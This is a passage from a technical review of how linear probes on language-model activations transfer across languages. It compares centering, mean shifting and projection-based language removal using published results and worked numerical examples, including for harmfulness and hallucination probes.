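However, those in-language scores are inflated. WavLM, an encoder trained only on English speech, averaged 48% on the Bible recordings, compared with 13% on the non-English languages in FLEURS. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier conclude that a probe can exploit peculiarities of one speaker's voice and recording equipment. Each language has a single speaker, so the language mean includes the average effect of that speaker's voice, and centering removes it along with the average effect of the language. The in-language advantage remained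 after centering, so it must come from something more complex than a constant offset.

A probe trained on all the Bible languages at once can rely less on any one voice. On the same verses, it scored 24% with MMS-1B and 19% with XEUS, and centering brought the held-out probes closer to those scores. For low-resource speech, the advantage that centering fails to recover was partly unrelated to meaning, so the results don't show that centering fails to recover meaning.

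### Transfer and distance

Rahbar's grammar probes give the clearest evidence that transfer accuracy falls as languages get more distant, although that study didn't test centering. Applying each of the 17 probes to the other 16 languages gives 272 ordered pairs. On the study's distance scale, German is 0.10 from English and Turkish is 0.49. Distance and transfer accuracy have a correlation of −0.66, so distance accounts for a little over 40% of the variation in accuracy.

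Other studies also find a loss but differ on its size. *Shared Doubt* (2026) describes a French-trained probe that estimates whether a model's answer is correct. In many settings it performed nearly as well as probes trained on the target language, and occasionally better, but its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones generally declined with linguistic distance. In the speech study, transfer between single languages was good for Hindi–Urdu and Lao–Thai but poor for English–Hindi.

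The finding in *Shared Doubt* counts against centering, because centering can't improve how a linear probe ranks right and wrong answers. If language distance mainly damages the ranking, centering will recover a smaller share of the accuracy gap in distant languages, even if it moves the threshold more. Rahbar's study can't show whether distance mainly damages the ranking, because it measures transfer only by accuracy.

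The concept may matter more than the distance between languages. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports probes for negation in four languages, including Chinese, and in six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Probes at the middle layers were perfectly accurate within a language and transferred with high accuracy between most pairs, even though the researchers chose the layer by in-language accuracy and did not try to favour transfer. For a concept like this, centering has hardly any lost accuracy to recover.

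Hallucination is a much harder case. *CrossHallu* (2026) found that hallucination signals generally transferred better between subject areas than between languages. Datta and colleagues' English detectors transferred badly, but a single detector trained on all the languages did almost as well as separate ones. Training it requires labelled examples in each language. Mean shifting can be done without them, but it didn't help Singh's hallucination probes on Hinglish.

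Transfer also depends on which language the probe is trained on. In Xiao and colleagues' study, Khmer was the worst target and, relative to its own accuracy, the best source. They suggest that the features a Khmer probe relies on also exist in English activations, while some English features are missing in Khmer. A simpler explanation is that Khmer probes start from a lower accuracy and have less to lose. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), by contrast, reports that grammar probes trained on English transferred better than those trained on other languages in a small Llama model. Averages over all sources and targets, which both Xiao and colleagues and Rahbar report, are therefore a poor guide to how well an English probe transfers.

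The distance between languages could at least help in choosing a substitute mean. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) gave models worked examples in English followed by a question in another language, and added the average activation difference between the two languages at one layer. This improved the answers over prompting with English examples alone in three tasks covering 19 languages. When they substituted a difference computed for another language, it recovered more of the gain if that language was closely related to the question's language. This suggests that a probe for a language with no stored mean should use the mean of a related language, although the result may not carry over, because a model's answers depend on far more than a probe's threshold does.

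### Languages with no working probe

Rahbar's probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic failed, so some of the loss in distant languages is not a transfer loss. These four languages are the source in 64 of the 272 pairs, and 116 pairs include at least one of them as source or target. Without those 116 pairs, distance explains 22% of the variation in transfer, about half as much as before, and the estimate becomes very uncertain. Resampling the 13 remaining languages gives a 95% interval for the correlation of −0.77 to +0.18.

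A language distant from English can still have an accurate probe. Finnish, which is unrelated to English, had the highest in-language accuracy at 90%, while German, which is closely related, was only just above the threshold at 60% to 65%. But until someone trains a working Hindi probe, perhaps on another layer, there is no in-language accuracy to compare a corrected Hindi result with.

Speech encoders have a milder version of the same problem. With OmniASR-W2V-7B, in-language probes averaged 68% accuracy on FLEURS for high-resource languages, 22% for mid-resource languages and 12% for low-resource languages, which include Amharic, Khmer, Lao and Māori. An accuracy of 12% is far above chance, but a transferred probe that matched it would still be wrong about seven times out of eight, so it wouldn't be a useful detector. Increasing the encoder's size from 300 million to 7 billion parameters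 added 54 points in high-resource languages but only 6 in low-resource ones.

### The "centered" probe in the African-language safety study

Oppong and colleagues are the most likely place to look for centering in low-resource languages. They trained a probe on harmful and harmless English prompts, applied it to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and describe its input as the "centered hidden representation". They don't say which mean they subtracted, and the possibilities have very different consequences:

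- If they subtracted the English mean from every prompt, the probe's scores are the same as with no centering. The constant b absorbs the change.
- If they subtracted each language's own mean, this is per-language centering. A constant shift could then no longer explain a low score.
- If they subtracted the mean of each language's harmless prompts, as they do when computing the direction of harm, the correction needs to know which prompts are harmless. The average harmless prompt would then get the same score in every language.

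Oppong and colleagues' results don't show how much accuracy the subtraction restores. They report the average probability of harm that the probe assigned to harmful prompts, which was often low in Hausa and Twi, higher in Amharic for some models, and high in Swahili for Llama and Mistral. They give no accuracy figures, no probabilities for harmless prompts in these languages, and no results without the subtraction for comparison. The high Swahili probabilities could mean that the probe recognises harm in Swahili, or that it scores all Swahili text high. The second explanation is plausible for Mistral, where the Swahili direction of harm points slightly away from the English one.

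Another of their measurements says more about what centering could achieve. They took the difference between the average harmful and harmless prompt in each language and measured how far it extends along the English difference, as a percentage of the English length. For a probe that uses the English difference as its direction w, this is how far apart the two classes are in the other language compared with English. A shift of the whole language leaves it unchanged, so centering does too. These are the percentages for direct translations at layer 16:

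| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

If such a probe were 98% accurate in English and the scores had the same spread in every language, its accuracy with ideal centering would be 71% for Swahili in Llama. In the other eleven cases it would be between 44% and 57%, which is close to guessing. Prompts that native speakers had adapted to the local culture gave similar percentages, so literal translation doesn't explain these results.

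That is more pessimistic than Aziz and colleagues' results suggest, and Oppong and colleagues' choice of prompts may explain some of the conflict. The harmful prompts in all four languages are translations from one English dataset, but the harmless ones come from other collections. The harmless Twi texts, for example, come from a set of translated English–Twi sentences, and the Hausa and Swahili ones from a collection of instructions. The measured difference between harmful and harmless prompts therefore includes differences between the collections, which may not be the same in Twi as in English. If language means were computed from such samples, the correction would have the same problem.

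### Which distant languages remain untested

Xiao and colleagues' three-language test shows that mean shifting can work between unrelated languages, since Thai and Chinese belong to different language families from English. But both have far more text on the web than Khmer or Lao. None of the studies of large language models discussed here reports accuracy for an individual low-resource language pair before and after mean shifting, alongside the accuracy of an in-language probe. They report the effect on Khmer and Lao only as part of an average, and they report no accuracy for Amharic, Hausa, Swahili or Twi. The speech study covers many low-resource languages, but it reports the effect of centering only as an average over each set of recordings.

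The closest substitute comes from Aziz and colleagues, who corrected a harmfulness probe's threshold with a few labelled examples. Mean shifting should recover much of the same accuracy if each language's unlabelled sample contains the same proportion of harmful prompts. This would be easy to check because their prompts already have labels. One could hide the labels, compute each language's mean, and compare the resulting threshold with the one set from labelled examples. A probe trained in the target language at the same layer would then show how much of the remaining loss no threshold could recover.

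## How much language information survives the removal

Equalising the language means usually leaves plenty of information about language. After Punglia and colleagues deleted ten language directions from the activations of four large language models, newly trained linear classifiers still identified the language of new text more than 99.7% of the time. This result is compatible with the equal-means theorem, and it doesn't mean a concept probe will transfer badly.

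### What "removed" can mean

Researchers who report removing language may mean any of three things:

- **A frozen language classifier fails.** They train a classifier on unedited activations and test it on edited ones. Failure shows that the edit disturbed the directions this classifier relied on.
- **A retrained linear classifier fails.** They train a new classifier on the edited activations. Failure suggests that no weighted sum of an activation's entries identifies the language, at least in text like the text they used.
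- **Every possible classifier fails.** This requires edited activations to have the same distribution in every language, not just the same mean. Experiments can disprove it but can't prove it, because a better classifier might still succeed.

A frozen language classifier can fail after the removal even though the activations still contain language information. Suppose English activations are at −1 and Hindi activations at +1 along each of two directions, and the classifier uses only the first. Deleting the first direction makes that classifier useless, but a new classifier can use the second to tell the languages apart without error.

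### Centering in multilingual BERT

Libovický and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the language of Wikipedia sentences in 73 languages, where random guessing would be right 1.4% of the time. They also used cosine similarity to match sentences with their translations in six languages, with 3,000 sentences per language. The table gives accuracy at the best layer for each task. The last column shows results for a linear map into the English activation space, fitted on 500 to 3,000 translation pairs per language.

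| Sentence vector | Language, uncorrected | Language, centered | Translation, uncorrected | Translation, centered | Translation, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, average over tokens | 96.0% | 85.3% | 77.6% | 83.8% | 98.3% |
| mBERT, start-of-text marker | 93.5% | 86.7% | 63.9% | 68.4% | 91.5% |
| DistilmBERT (a smaller mBERT), average over tokens | 95.3% | 82.6% | 60.0% | 77.0% | 98.0% |
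| XLM-R, average over tokens | 95.0% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 92.3% | 99.6% |

Centering removed about a quarter of mBERT's matching errors, but the language of most sentences was still easy to identify. The linear map removed most of the remaining errors, so it corrected much of the difference that centering had left between translations.

The 85.3% is the highest accuracy at any layer after centering. On validation data, mBERT's best layer for identifying language was layer 5 before centering and layer 1 after it. The middle layers, where probes transfer best, may therefore have kept less language information than the table suggests.

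### Why 85% is surprisingly high

Libovický and colleagues say they computed the language means on the classifier's training data. If so, the equal-means theorem implies that training could not have improved on a constant guess, and accuracy on new sentences should have been close to 1.4%.

A hidden nonlinear layer can't explain the discrepancy. The classifier had about 56,000 parameters, the number a single linear layer needs for 768 inputs and 73 languages.

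Errors in the estimated means can't explain it either. Suppose the means had come from n other sentences per language. Each estimate would be slightly off, leaving a new difference between any two languages. For activations with d entries, an ideal linear classifier would find two languages separated by about

√(2d/n)

times the spread within a language. (This assumes bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance and independent samples.) With 768 entries and 100,000 sentences, the separation is only 0.12, enough to identify about 2% of sentences correctly among 73 languages.

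Centering did work as the theorem predicts on static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. Accuracy at identifying the language, out of 44, fell from 99.5% to 2.3%, the rate expected from guessing.

The mBERT result is harder to interpret because it differs between the 2019 and 2020 versions of the study. In 2019, Libovický and colleagues reported that centering lowered accuracy for mBERT's token averages from 91.9% to 28.5%. In the 2020 version, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 85.3%. The figures for the start-of-text marker and the description of how they computed the means are identical in both versions, and they don't explain the change in either.

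The most likely explanation is that the subtracted mean was not the exact average of the vectors the classifier was trained on. For example, it may have been a mean over all tokens, which would not exactly match the average of the sentence vectors. This is a guess, and a mean over all tokens wouldn't explain the start-of-text result, since each sentence has only one start-of-text marker. Either way, the 85% is poor evidence of how much language information survives exact centering.

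### Language directions from one set of maths problems, tested on another

Punglia and colleagues found their language directions using competition problems from the MATH dataset, machine-translated from English. They then removed those directions from activations on MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school problems professionally translated into the same eleven languages. All activations came from the last token of the prompt.

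The language classifiers used logistic regression. In each of five rounds, Punglia and colleagues trained them on 200 MGSM problems and tested them on the other 50, keeping all translations of a problem in the same set.

The table shows the results of deleting ten directions at one middle layer per model. LSAR uses the language means to find these directions, and DIFFPCA uses differences between translations. One control deletes the directions along which activations vary most, found without language labels, and the other deletes random directions. Every classifier was 100% accurate before the deletion, and shuffling the labels gave about 9% accuracy.

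| Model | Frozen, LSAR | Frozen, DIFFPCA | Frozen, high-variance | Frozen, random | Retrained, any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 44.1% | 36.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 49.4% | 29.1% | 100% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 92.5% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |

The retrained classifiers still identified the language with at least 99.71% accuracy in every test, including tests at every layer and tests that deleted up to 100 directions. Using only the frozen classifiers, one might have wrongly concluded that LSAR had removed most of the language information from three of the models.

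In the high-variance control, deleting directions chosen without any language labels hurt frozen classifiers about as much as deleting the language directions did, and more in Qwen3 and GLM. A frozen classifier's failure therefore doesn't show that the deleted directions were specific to language. The random control rules out only the possibility that deleting any ten directions would have the same effect.

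Frozen accuracy doesn't fall steadily as more directions are deleted. In R1-Distill, deleting ten DIFFPCA directions lowered it to 92.5%, but deleting 100 lowered it only to 99.5%, possibly because errors along different directions cancel, as they seemed to in Xie and colleagues' French reviews.

Some of the tests only shrank the language component. A linear classifier can undo shrinking by using larger weights, so it should still be able to identify the language in those tests. Full deletion is a stricter test, and the retrained classifiers could still identify the language after it.

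### How much of the translation differences the directions capture

The table extends the earlier figures to all four models. It shows the share of the squared length of translation differences that ten directions capture at the middle layer where LSAR captured least. Punglia and colleagues fitted the directions on half of the MATH problems for the MATH columns and on all 7,500 MATH problems for the MGSM columns.

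| Model | LSAR, MATH | LSAR, MGSM | DIFFPCA, MATH | DIFFPCA, MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1% | 29.7% | 47.9% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.2% | 44.8% | 60.8% | 46.2% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 41.5% | 32.8% | 47.9% | 39.5% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 45.9% | 24.0% | 49.4% | 29.6% |

On MGSM, more than half of the translation difference lay outside the subspace in every model. In GLM, the high-variance directions captured 34.6%, which was more than LSAR captured, as in R1-Distill. Ten random directions captured only 0.3% for Qwen2.5 on MATH, the only case reported.

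In all four models, LSAR captured 9 to 22 points less on MGSM than on MATH. Punglia and colleagues caution that the two tests also used different amounts of fitting data, but the change of text is the more likely cause because the MGSM test used twice as much data, which should have helped.

### A language mean depends on the text

The retrained classifiers identified the language of edited MGSM activations, so by the theorem the languages' means still differed there. Deleting all ten LSAR directions makes the means equal on MATH, so the difference between two languages' means must vary between the two sets of problems.

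Let δ_MATH and δ_MGSM be the differences between the Hindi and English means on each dataset, and let P be the projection that deletes the language directions. Because P was chosen to make Pδ_MATH = 0,

Pδ_MGSM = P(δ_MGSM − δ_MATH)

The removal leaves only the change in the language difference from one dataset to the other, except for any part of that change that lies in the deleted subspace. Under the additive hypothesis, each language would add the same vector to every text, so the difference would not change.

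Translated text gives both languages the same content, but the model may represent that content differently in each language. Competition problems, for instance, contain many formulas that look the same in Hindi and English, while grade-school problems are mostly prose. The difference between Hindi and English activations could easily be larger in prose or point in a different direction, though Punglia and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

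Even a small remaining difference between the means can identify the language. Suppose the original difference has length 10 and changes by only 0.5 on new text, so subtraction leaves a difference of 0.5. If activations have a standard deviation of 0.1 along that direction, the means are five standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them classifies 99.4% of texts correctly.

Some models keep language information in directions along which their activations vary little. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) describes classifiers that identify which of ten languages a single word is in. In the middle layers of the Qwen3 models, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM model, classifiers using the directions that account for 98% of the variance had accuracy close to chance, while those using the remaining directions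 were at least 99% accurate. The pattern did not appear in two other model families, OPT and XGLM.

Another test, which used different text after fitting the eraser, had a less extreme result. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*, fitted LEACE on 2,560 sentences per language from two translation datasets, then trained and tested new linear classifiers on a third, FLORES+. The classifiers still identified the language with about 50–80% accuracy for the 12 languages used to fit LEACE, and nearly 100% for other languages.

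Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that the change of text may be responsible, or that the classifiers overfitted because they had few training sentences. Overfitting is less convincing, because it normally lowers accuracy on separate test sentences. Errors in the estimated means are another candidate. The formula above gives a rough upper estimate of what they could contribute:

| Test | Entries per activation | Texts per language | Accuracy from estimation error alone | Observed accuracy |
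|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamamoto and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, 12 languages | 4,096 | 2,560 | about 39% | 50–80% across three models |
| Punglia and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, 11 languages | 3,584 | 7,500 | about 23% | over 99.9% |

Estimation error could therefore explain a good part of Yamamoto and colleagues' result but little of Punglia and colleagues'. It probably explains less than this estimate suggests, because both studies used translated text, where some of the errors are the same in every language and cancel out.

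The classifier's accuracy after removal also depends on whether it is trained on the text used to compute the correction. Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, studied encoders that match captions with images. LEACE lowered a classifier's accuracy at identifying which of 13 languages a caption was in from over 99% to between 3% and 5%, below the 7.7% expected from guessing. They fitted LEACE on translated captions from the COCO image collection, and describe training the classifier on COCO captions before testing it on a different collection.

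If those were the same captions, the theorem guarantees that the classifier had nothing to learn, even if the means still differed in the other collection. According to a footnote, however, they refitted the classifier on the other collection. If so, the removal carried over to new text, unlike in the two tests above.

Languages can look mixed in a plot even when a classifier can still tell them apart, so checking what survives the removal requires retraining a classifier. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) shows German and French summaries of Swiss court cases forming a single cluster after LEACE, and treats this as a sign that a linear classifier can no longer separate the languages. In Yamamoto and colleagues' plots, the 12 fitted languages also mix after LEACE, but classifiers could still identify the language of many sentences. A two-dimensional plot can easily miss a difference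 along a direction with little variation.

### Differences that only nonlinear classifiers can use

Even if every language had the same mean on the text being tested, a nonlinear classifier could still identify the language from differences in spread and shape. Suppose English and Hindi activations both average zero, but the Hindi standard deviation is 1.5 times as large. Along one direction, the best rule is to answer "Hindi" for values far from zero, which is right about 60% of the time. If the same holds in 50 independent directions, a classifier that adds up the squared values is right about 98% of the time.

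Chang and colleagues found that spread differs between languages in XLM-R, so this kind of information probably survives centering in real models too. This is an inference, because Libovický, Punglia, Yamamoto and their colleagues all used linear classifiers. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) note in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* that nonlinear classifiers can still recover a concept after linear removal, but their experiments concern attributes such as gender and race.

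Tests on unedited activations can't show how much language information survives the removal. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that small neural networks identified language less than one percentage point better on average than linear classifiers. The linear classifiers were over 90% accurate at every layer after the first in all six models, which left the neural networks little room to do better. Once the languages' mean activations are equal, a neural network's advantage could be much larger.

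Hiding language from nonlinear classifiers is also difficult in practice. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to edit caption vectors so that a second network couldn't identify their language. A fresh classifier trained on the edited vectors still identified the language with about 98% accuracy for both of the original encoders.

### Why a concept probe can still transfer

A language classifier can be trained to use any direction in activation space that separates the languages. A concept probe's direction, w, is already fixed by its own training, so a difference between languages shifts the probe's average score only if that difference has a component along w.

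In a space with thousands of dimensions, a difference between language means that is unrelated to the concept will usually be nearly perpendicular to w. Suppose activations have 3,584 entries that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and two language means are 5 apart in a random direction. A language classifier would be right 99.4% of the time, but the concept probe's scores would typically shift by only 5/√3,584, or about 0.08. In the earlier worked example, a shift that small lowers balanced accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

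Real differences between languages aren't random, so the shift could be much larger. But experiments also suggest that identifying language and matching meaning are largely separate. Libovický and colleagues fine-tuned a version of mBERT to hide the language from classifiers. After centering, classifiers using its start-of-text marker identified the language of 33.7% of sentences, compared with 86.7% for ordinary mBERT. The share of translations matched correctly was almost the same, at 68.6% and 68.4%. (The figures come from the best layer for each task, so the comparison is rough.)

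Probes may transfer well even when no language information is removed. Xiao and colleagues' false-premise probes were 86% accurate in other languages at layer 18 without correction, although language is normally easy to identify at such layers. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) points out that a successful classifier shows that activations contain some information, but doesn't show that the model uses it. Similarly, a concept probe doesn't have to use the language information that a language classifier can find.

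The leftover information matters more when a probe is trained on several languages. If the concept is more common in one language than in the others, the probe can still use language as a shortcut, because retraining can fit it to whatever language directions remain. Balancing the classes within each language removes the correlation between language and concept that makes the shortcut useful.

To check whether any displacement between the languages remains, it is more useful to compare a probe's average scores on the same texts in its training language and the other language than to train a language classifier.

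## When removing language also removes the concept

Removing language costs a probe nothing if three things are true:

- **Equal proportions.** The concept is equally common in each language's text sample, so the difference between two language means contains none of the concept.
- **No overlap.** The concept direction lies outside the language subspace, so deleting the subspace leaves it intact.
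- **Shared meaning.** The concept means the same in every language, so nothing about it is specific to one of them.

Centering needs equal proportions and a shared meaning. Projection removal needs all three.

### When one sample contains more of the concept

In the worked example, scores average +1 with the concept and −1 without it, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Suppose Hindi activations are not displaced, so an English probe is already 84% accurate in Hindi. Suppose also that 80% of the Hindi sample contains the concept, compared with half of the English sample. The average Hindi score is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while the English average is 0. Mean shifting subtracts this 0.6 as if it were a difference between the languages, which moves the Hindi class averages to +0.4 and −1.6.

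| Result on the Hindi sample | Before centering | After centering |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on texts with the concept | 84% | 66% |
| Correct on texts without it | 84% | 95% |
| Accuracy on the whole sample | 84% | 71% |
| Balanced accuracy | 84% | 80% |
| Share of texts flagged | 70% | 54% |

The concept is present in 80% of this sample, so the corrected probe is less accurate than always predicting "concept present". Balanced accuracy reflects little of this loss, and AUROC reflects none of it, staying at 0.92.

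This could easily happen with a harmfulness probe. Suppose a team takes its English prompts from a benchmark that is half harmful and its Hindi prompts from a queue of user-reported messages, most of which are harmful. The Hindi mean then partly represents harmfulness, and subtracting it makes harmful Hindi prompts look less harmful to the probe. In the example, the share of these prompts that the probe misses rises from 16% to 34%.

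In general, if πₛ and πₜ are the shares of the two samples that contain the concept, and δ is the difference between average activations with and without it,

μₜ − μₛ = language shift + (πₜ − πₛ)δ

Only the difference in shares matters. Two samples that are both 80% harmful cause no error.

Centering removes the whole language shift but adds an error of (πₜ − πₛ) times the distance between the classes, which is 0.6 in the example. A mismatched sample is therefore still better than no correction when this error is smaller than the shift. If Hindi scores had been displaced by 1.5, centering with the same sample would still have raised balanced accuracy from 65% to 80%.

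When the displacement is small relative to the distance between the classes, a smaller mismatch between the samples' class shares is enough to make mean shifting harmful. For Xiao and colleagues' false-premise probes at layer 18, the earlier estimates are about 0.2 for the displacement and about 2.2 for the distance between the classes, so mean shifting would be harmful there if the shares differed by more than about 9 percentage points. At layer 4, the displacement was larger than the distance between the classes, so no mismatch could have cancelled the benefit.

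*Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (Burns and Steinhardt, 2021) reports the same problem in image classifiers. Burns and Steinhardt recomputed the means and variances that a network uses to normalise its activations, using unlabelled new images. On photos from ten classes with blur or other corruption, this raised accuracy from 72.3% to 83.6%. When the new images all came from one class, accuracy fell below 50%. Leaving the last 16 of the 37 normalisation layers unchanged kept accuracy high, but leaving early layers unchanged did not help. They attribute this to deeper layers representing the classes more strongly, which means a longer δ in the formula above.

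*Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) proposes a remedy for image classifiers, which is to correct only the features least sensitive to the class. A linear probe can't benefit from this, because only the part of a mean shift along the probe's weight vector w affects its scores.

Centering may cause errors even when the samples in each language have equal shares of harmful prompts, because the kinds of harm matter too. Suppose a probe scores requests for weapons far above its threshold and insults only just above it. If the Urdu and English samples have the same share of harmful prompts but more of the Urdu ones are about weapons, the average Urdu score is higher, and centering can push Urdu insults below the threshold. Burns and Steinhardt give a numerical example of this kind, in which one class is made up of two clusters whose proportions change.

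### Why better alignment doesn't solve it

When the proportion of harmful texts differs between languages, a more thorough correction can increase a probe's errors. Suppose the correction made the distributions of English and Hindi activations identical. Any probe would then flag the same share q of the texts in each language. If 50% of the English texts and 80% of the Hindi texts are harmful, the probe's error rates are at least |q − 0.5| in English and |q − 0.8| in Hindi, which add up to at least 0.3 for any q.

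Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a version that also covers imperfect alignment:

source error + target error ≥ ½(d_Y − d_Z)²

Here d_Y measures how much the label proportions differ, and d_Z measures how much the activation distributions differ. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The bound applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. Making the languages' activations more alike shrinks d_Z and so raises the minimum error. For the 50% and 80% samples, perfect alignment gives a minimum of 3.7%, far below the 30% from the simpler argument. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest.

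They also trained networks to recognise digits while making images from two collections indistinguishable. Accuracy on the new collection rose quickly and then declined, although accuracy on the training collection kept improving. The two collections contained the digits in different proportions, a condition the theorem requires for a loss.

The theorem puts no firm limit on centering, because centering leaves many differences between languages in place. But centering equalises the average scores across languages, which pushes the shares of texts flagged in each language closer together. In the worked example, the share of Hindi texts flagged fell from 70% to 54%, close to the 50% for English.

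If the proportions of harmful and harmless texts in the Hindi sample were known, one could weight the English texts to match before computing the English mean. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) estimates such proportions in unlabeled data from how often a classifier predicts each class. The English probe flags 84% of harmful texts and 16% of harmless ones. If it flags 70% of the Hindi sample, about 80% of the sample must be harmful.

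That calculation works only if harmful texts score similarly in both languages and harmless texts do too. Suppose half the Hindi texts are harmful, but every Hindi score is 1.5 too high. The probe then flags 84% of the texts, and the calculation gives an estimate of 100% harmful. The share of flagged texts is not enough to tell whether the scores are shifted or the sample contains more harmful texts.

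It is safer to compute the means from text that contains the concept in equal proportions in every language. Translated samples meet this condition for a concept like harmfulness, provided that translation preserves it. Neutral text, such as recipes, also works if it contains none of the concept in any language, because πₜ − πₛ is then zero. But both means must come from neutral text. If the English mean comes from a half-harmful training set and the Hindi mean from neutral text that scores like harmless prompts, mean shifting raises every Hindi score by 1, and the probe flags half of all harmless Hindi prompts.

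### When the concept lies partly in the language subspace

Projection removal has a further cost, even with perfectly matched samples. Split the concept direction, scaled to length 1, into a part inside the language subspace and a part outside it. Projection deletes the inside part. If the cosine between the concept direction and the subspace is 0.6, the part that remains has length

√(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8

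The class means were at +1 and −1, and they are now at +0.8 and −0.8 along the remaining direction. The noise along that direction still has a standard deviation of 1, so accuracy falls from 84% (Φ(1)) to 79% (Φ(0.8)). Retraining the probe doesn't help, because the activations no longer contain the rest of the separation.

| Cosine between concept direction and subspace | Separation that remains | Accuracy after projection |
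|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 84% |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 83% |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 79% |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 73% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |

(The table assumes equal noise in every direction.)

Small overlaps are almost harmless, and chance alone rarely produces a large one. For a random concept direction, the squared cosine averages r/d, where r is the number of deleted directions and d is the number of entries per activation. Deleting ten directions out of 3,584 removes about 0.3% of the squared length. Deleting 300 of mBERT's 768, as 20 rounds of INLP might, removes 39%, which would lower accuracy to about 78%. Concept directions aren't random, so a real overlap could be much larger or smaller.

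If the English and Hindi samples contain different proportions of harmful examples, the estimated language direction can overlap with the concept direction even when the true one does not. Suppose the true difference between English and Hindi has length 0.8 and is perpendicular to the concept direction. The 80% harmful Hindi sample adds a component of 0.6 along the concept direction. The measured difference then has length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with the concept direction, so deleting it causes the loss calculated above. If the true difference had length 5, the cosine would be only 0.12. The estimated language direction is therefore more reliable when the languages are farther apart.

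Centering avoids the overlap problem because it leaves the differences between Hindi texts intact. Even if the English–Hindi difference is parallel to the concept direction, the probe reaches 84% accuracy after centering with balanced samples, compared with 50% after projection.

*LEACE* proves that any fixed linear map that makes the language means equal must send the difference between them to zero. The method it introduces therefore also loses any concept information that a linear probe could have used along that difference.

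Methods that delete more directions to stop nonlinear classifiers from recovering the removed attribute can also weaken a concept, even when the data is balanced. Saillenfest and Lemberger removed dialect from representations of tweets in African-American and Standard American English, with happy and sad tweets equally common in both. Accuracy at detecting sentiment fell from 75.8% to 73.5% when they kept 75 dimensions, and to 70.2% when they kept 15.

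### When the language classifier uses the concept

The classifiers that INLP trains to identify the language may also use the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when other features already identify the language perfectly.

Take four texts whose activations have one coordinate for harm and one for language.

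| Text | Harm | Language | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful Hindi | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) |
| Harmless Hindi | −1 | 3 | (−2, 2) |
| Harmful English | 1 | −3 | (2, −2) |
| Harmless English | −1 | −1 | (0, 0) |

A classifier that uses only the language coordinate separates Hindi from English perfectly, with the nearest texts at a distance of 1 from its boundary. But a support vector machine finds the boundary with the largest distance to the nearest text. Giving harm and language equal weight puts all four texts at a distance of 1.41, so the support vector machine returns that boundary. Including harm increases the distance because the two texts nearest the original boundary are a harmful Hindi text and a harmless English one.

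Deleting the direction this classifier uses maps harmful Hindi and harmless English to the same point, so no probe can separate them, and further rounds of INLP can't restore the distinction. Harmful text was equally common in both languages, so balancing the samples would not have prevented this.

Here, the difference between the language means gives the correct language direction. The means are (0, 2) for Hindi and (0, −2) for English, so their difference has no harm component, and LSAR would delete only the language coordinate. INLP also finds the correct direction if each round uses texts from a single class, as Ravfogel and colleagues recommend, but that requires concept labels.

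To test how much this matters in practice, Kumar and colleagues built classifiers whose accuracy should not change after a successful removal. One used the encoder RoBERTa to decide whether a sentence contradicts another. Contradictions often contain words such as "nobody" and "never", so they trained the classifier on examples that gave it no reason to rely on them. They then used INLP to remove information about the presence of negation words from the activations. The classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance when negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP, but not when they were uncorrelated. In two sets of tweets, removing information about the author's gender or race similarly lowered accuracy on other tasks to below 60% when the task labels were correlated with the removed attribute.

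Stopping INLP as soon as accuracy drops is not a reliable safeguard. Kumar and colleagues tested a classifier on a synthetic task in which the task label and the unwanted feature's label agreed in 80% of examples. At the point where accuracy began to fall, changing the supposedly removed feature shifted the classifier's predicted probabilities by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal. The early rounds of INLP had mixed the unwanted feature into the directions the classifier used.

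None of these tests removed language, and all of them used INLP for long enough to delete a lot of information. Still, the correlated case is realistic for a multilingual harmfulness dataset. The uncorrelated results suggest that balancing the concept within each language prevents much of the damage, though it can't guarantee that the concept stays intact.

### Removing language while preserving the concept

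If labels for the concept are available, a removal method can use them to protect it. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, do this with a method called SPLINCE. For two languages and a concept that is either present or absent, SPLINCE looks for a matrix P with

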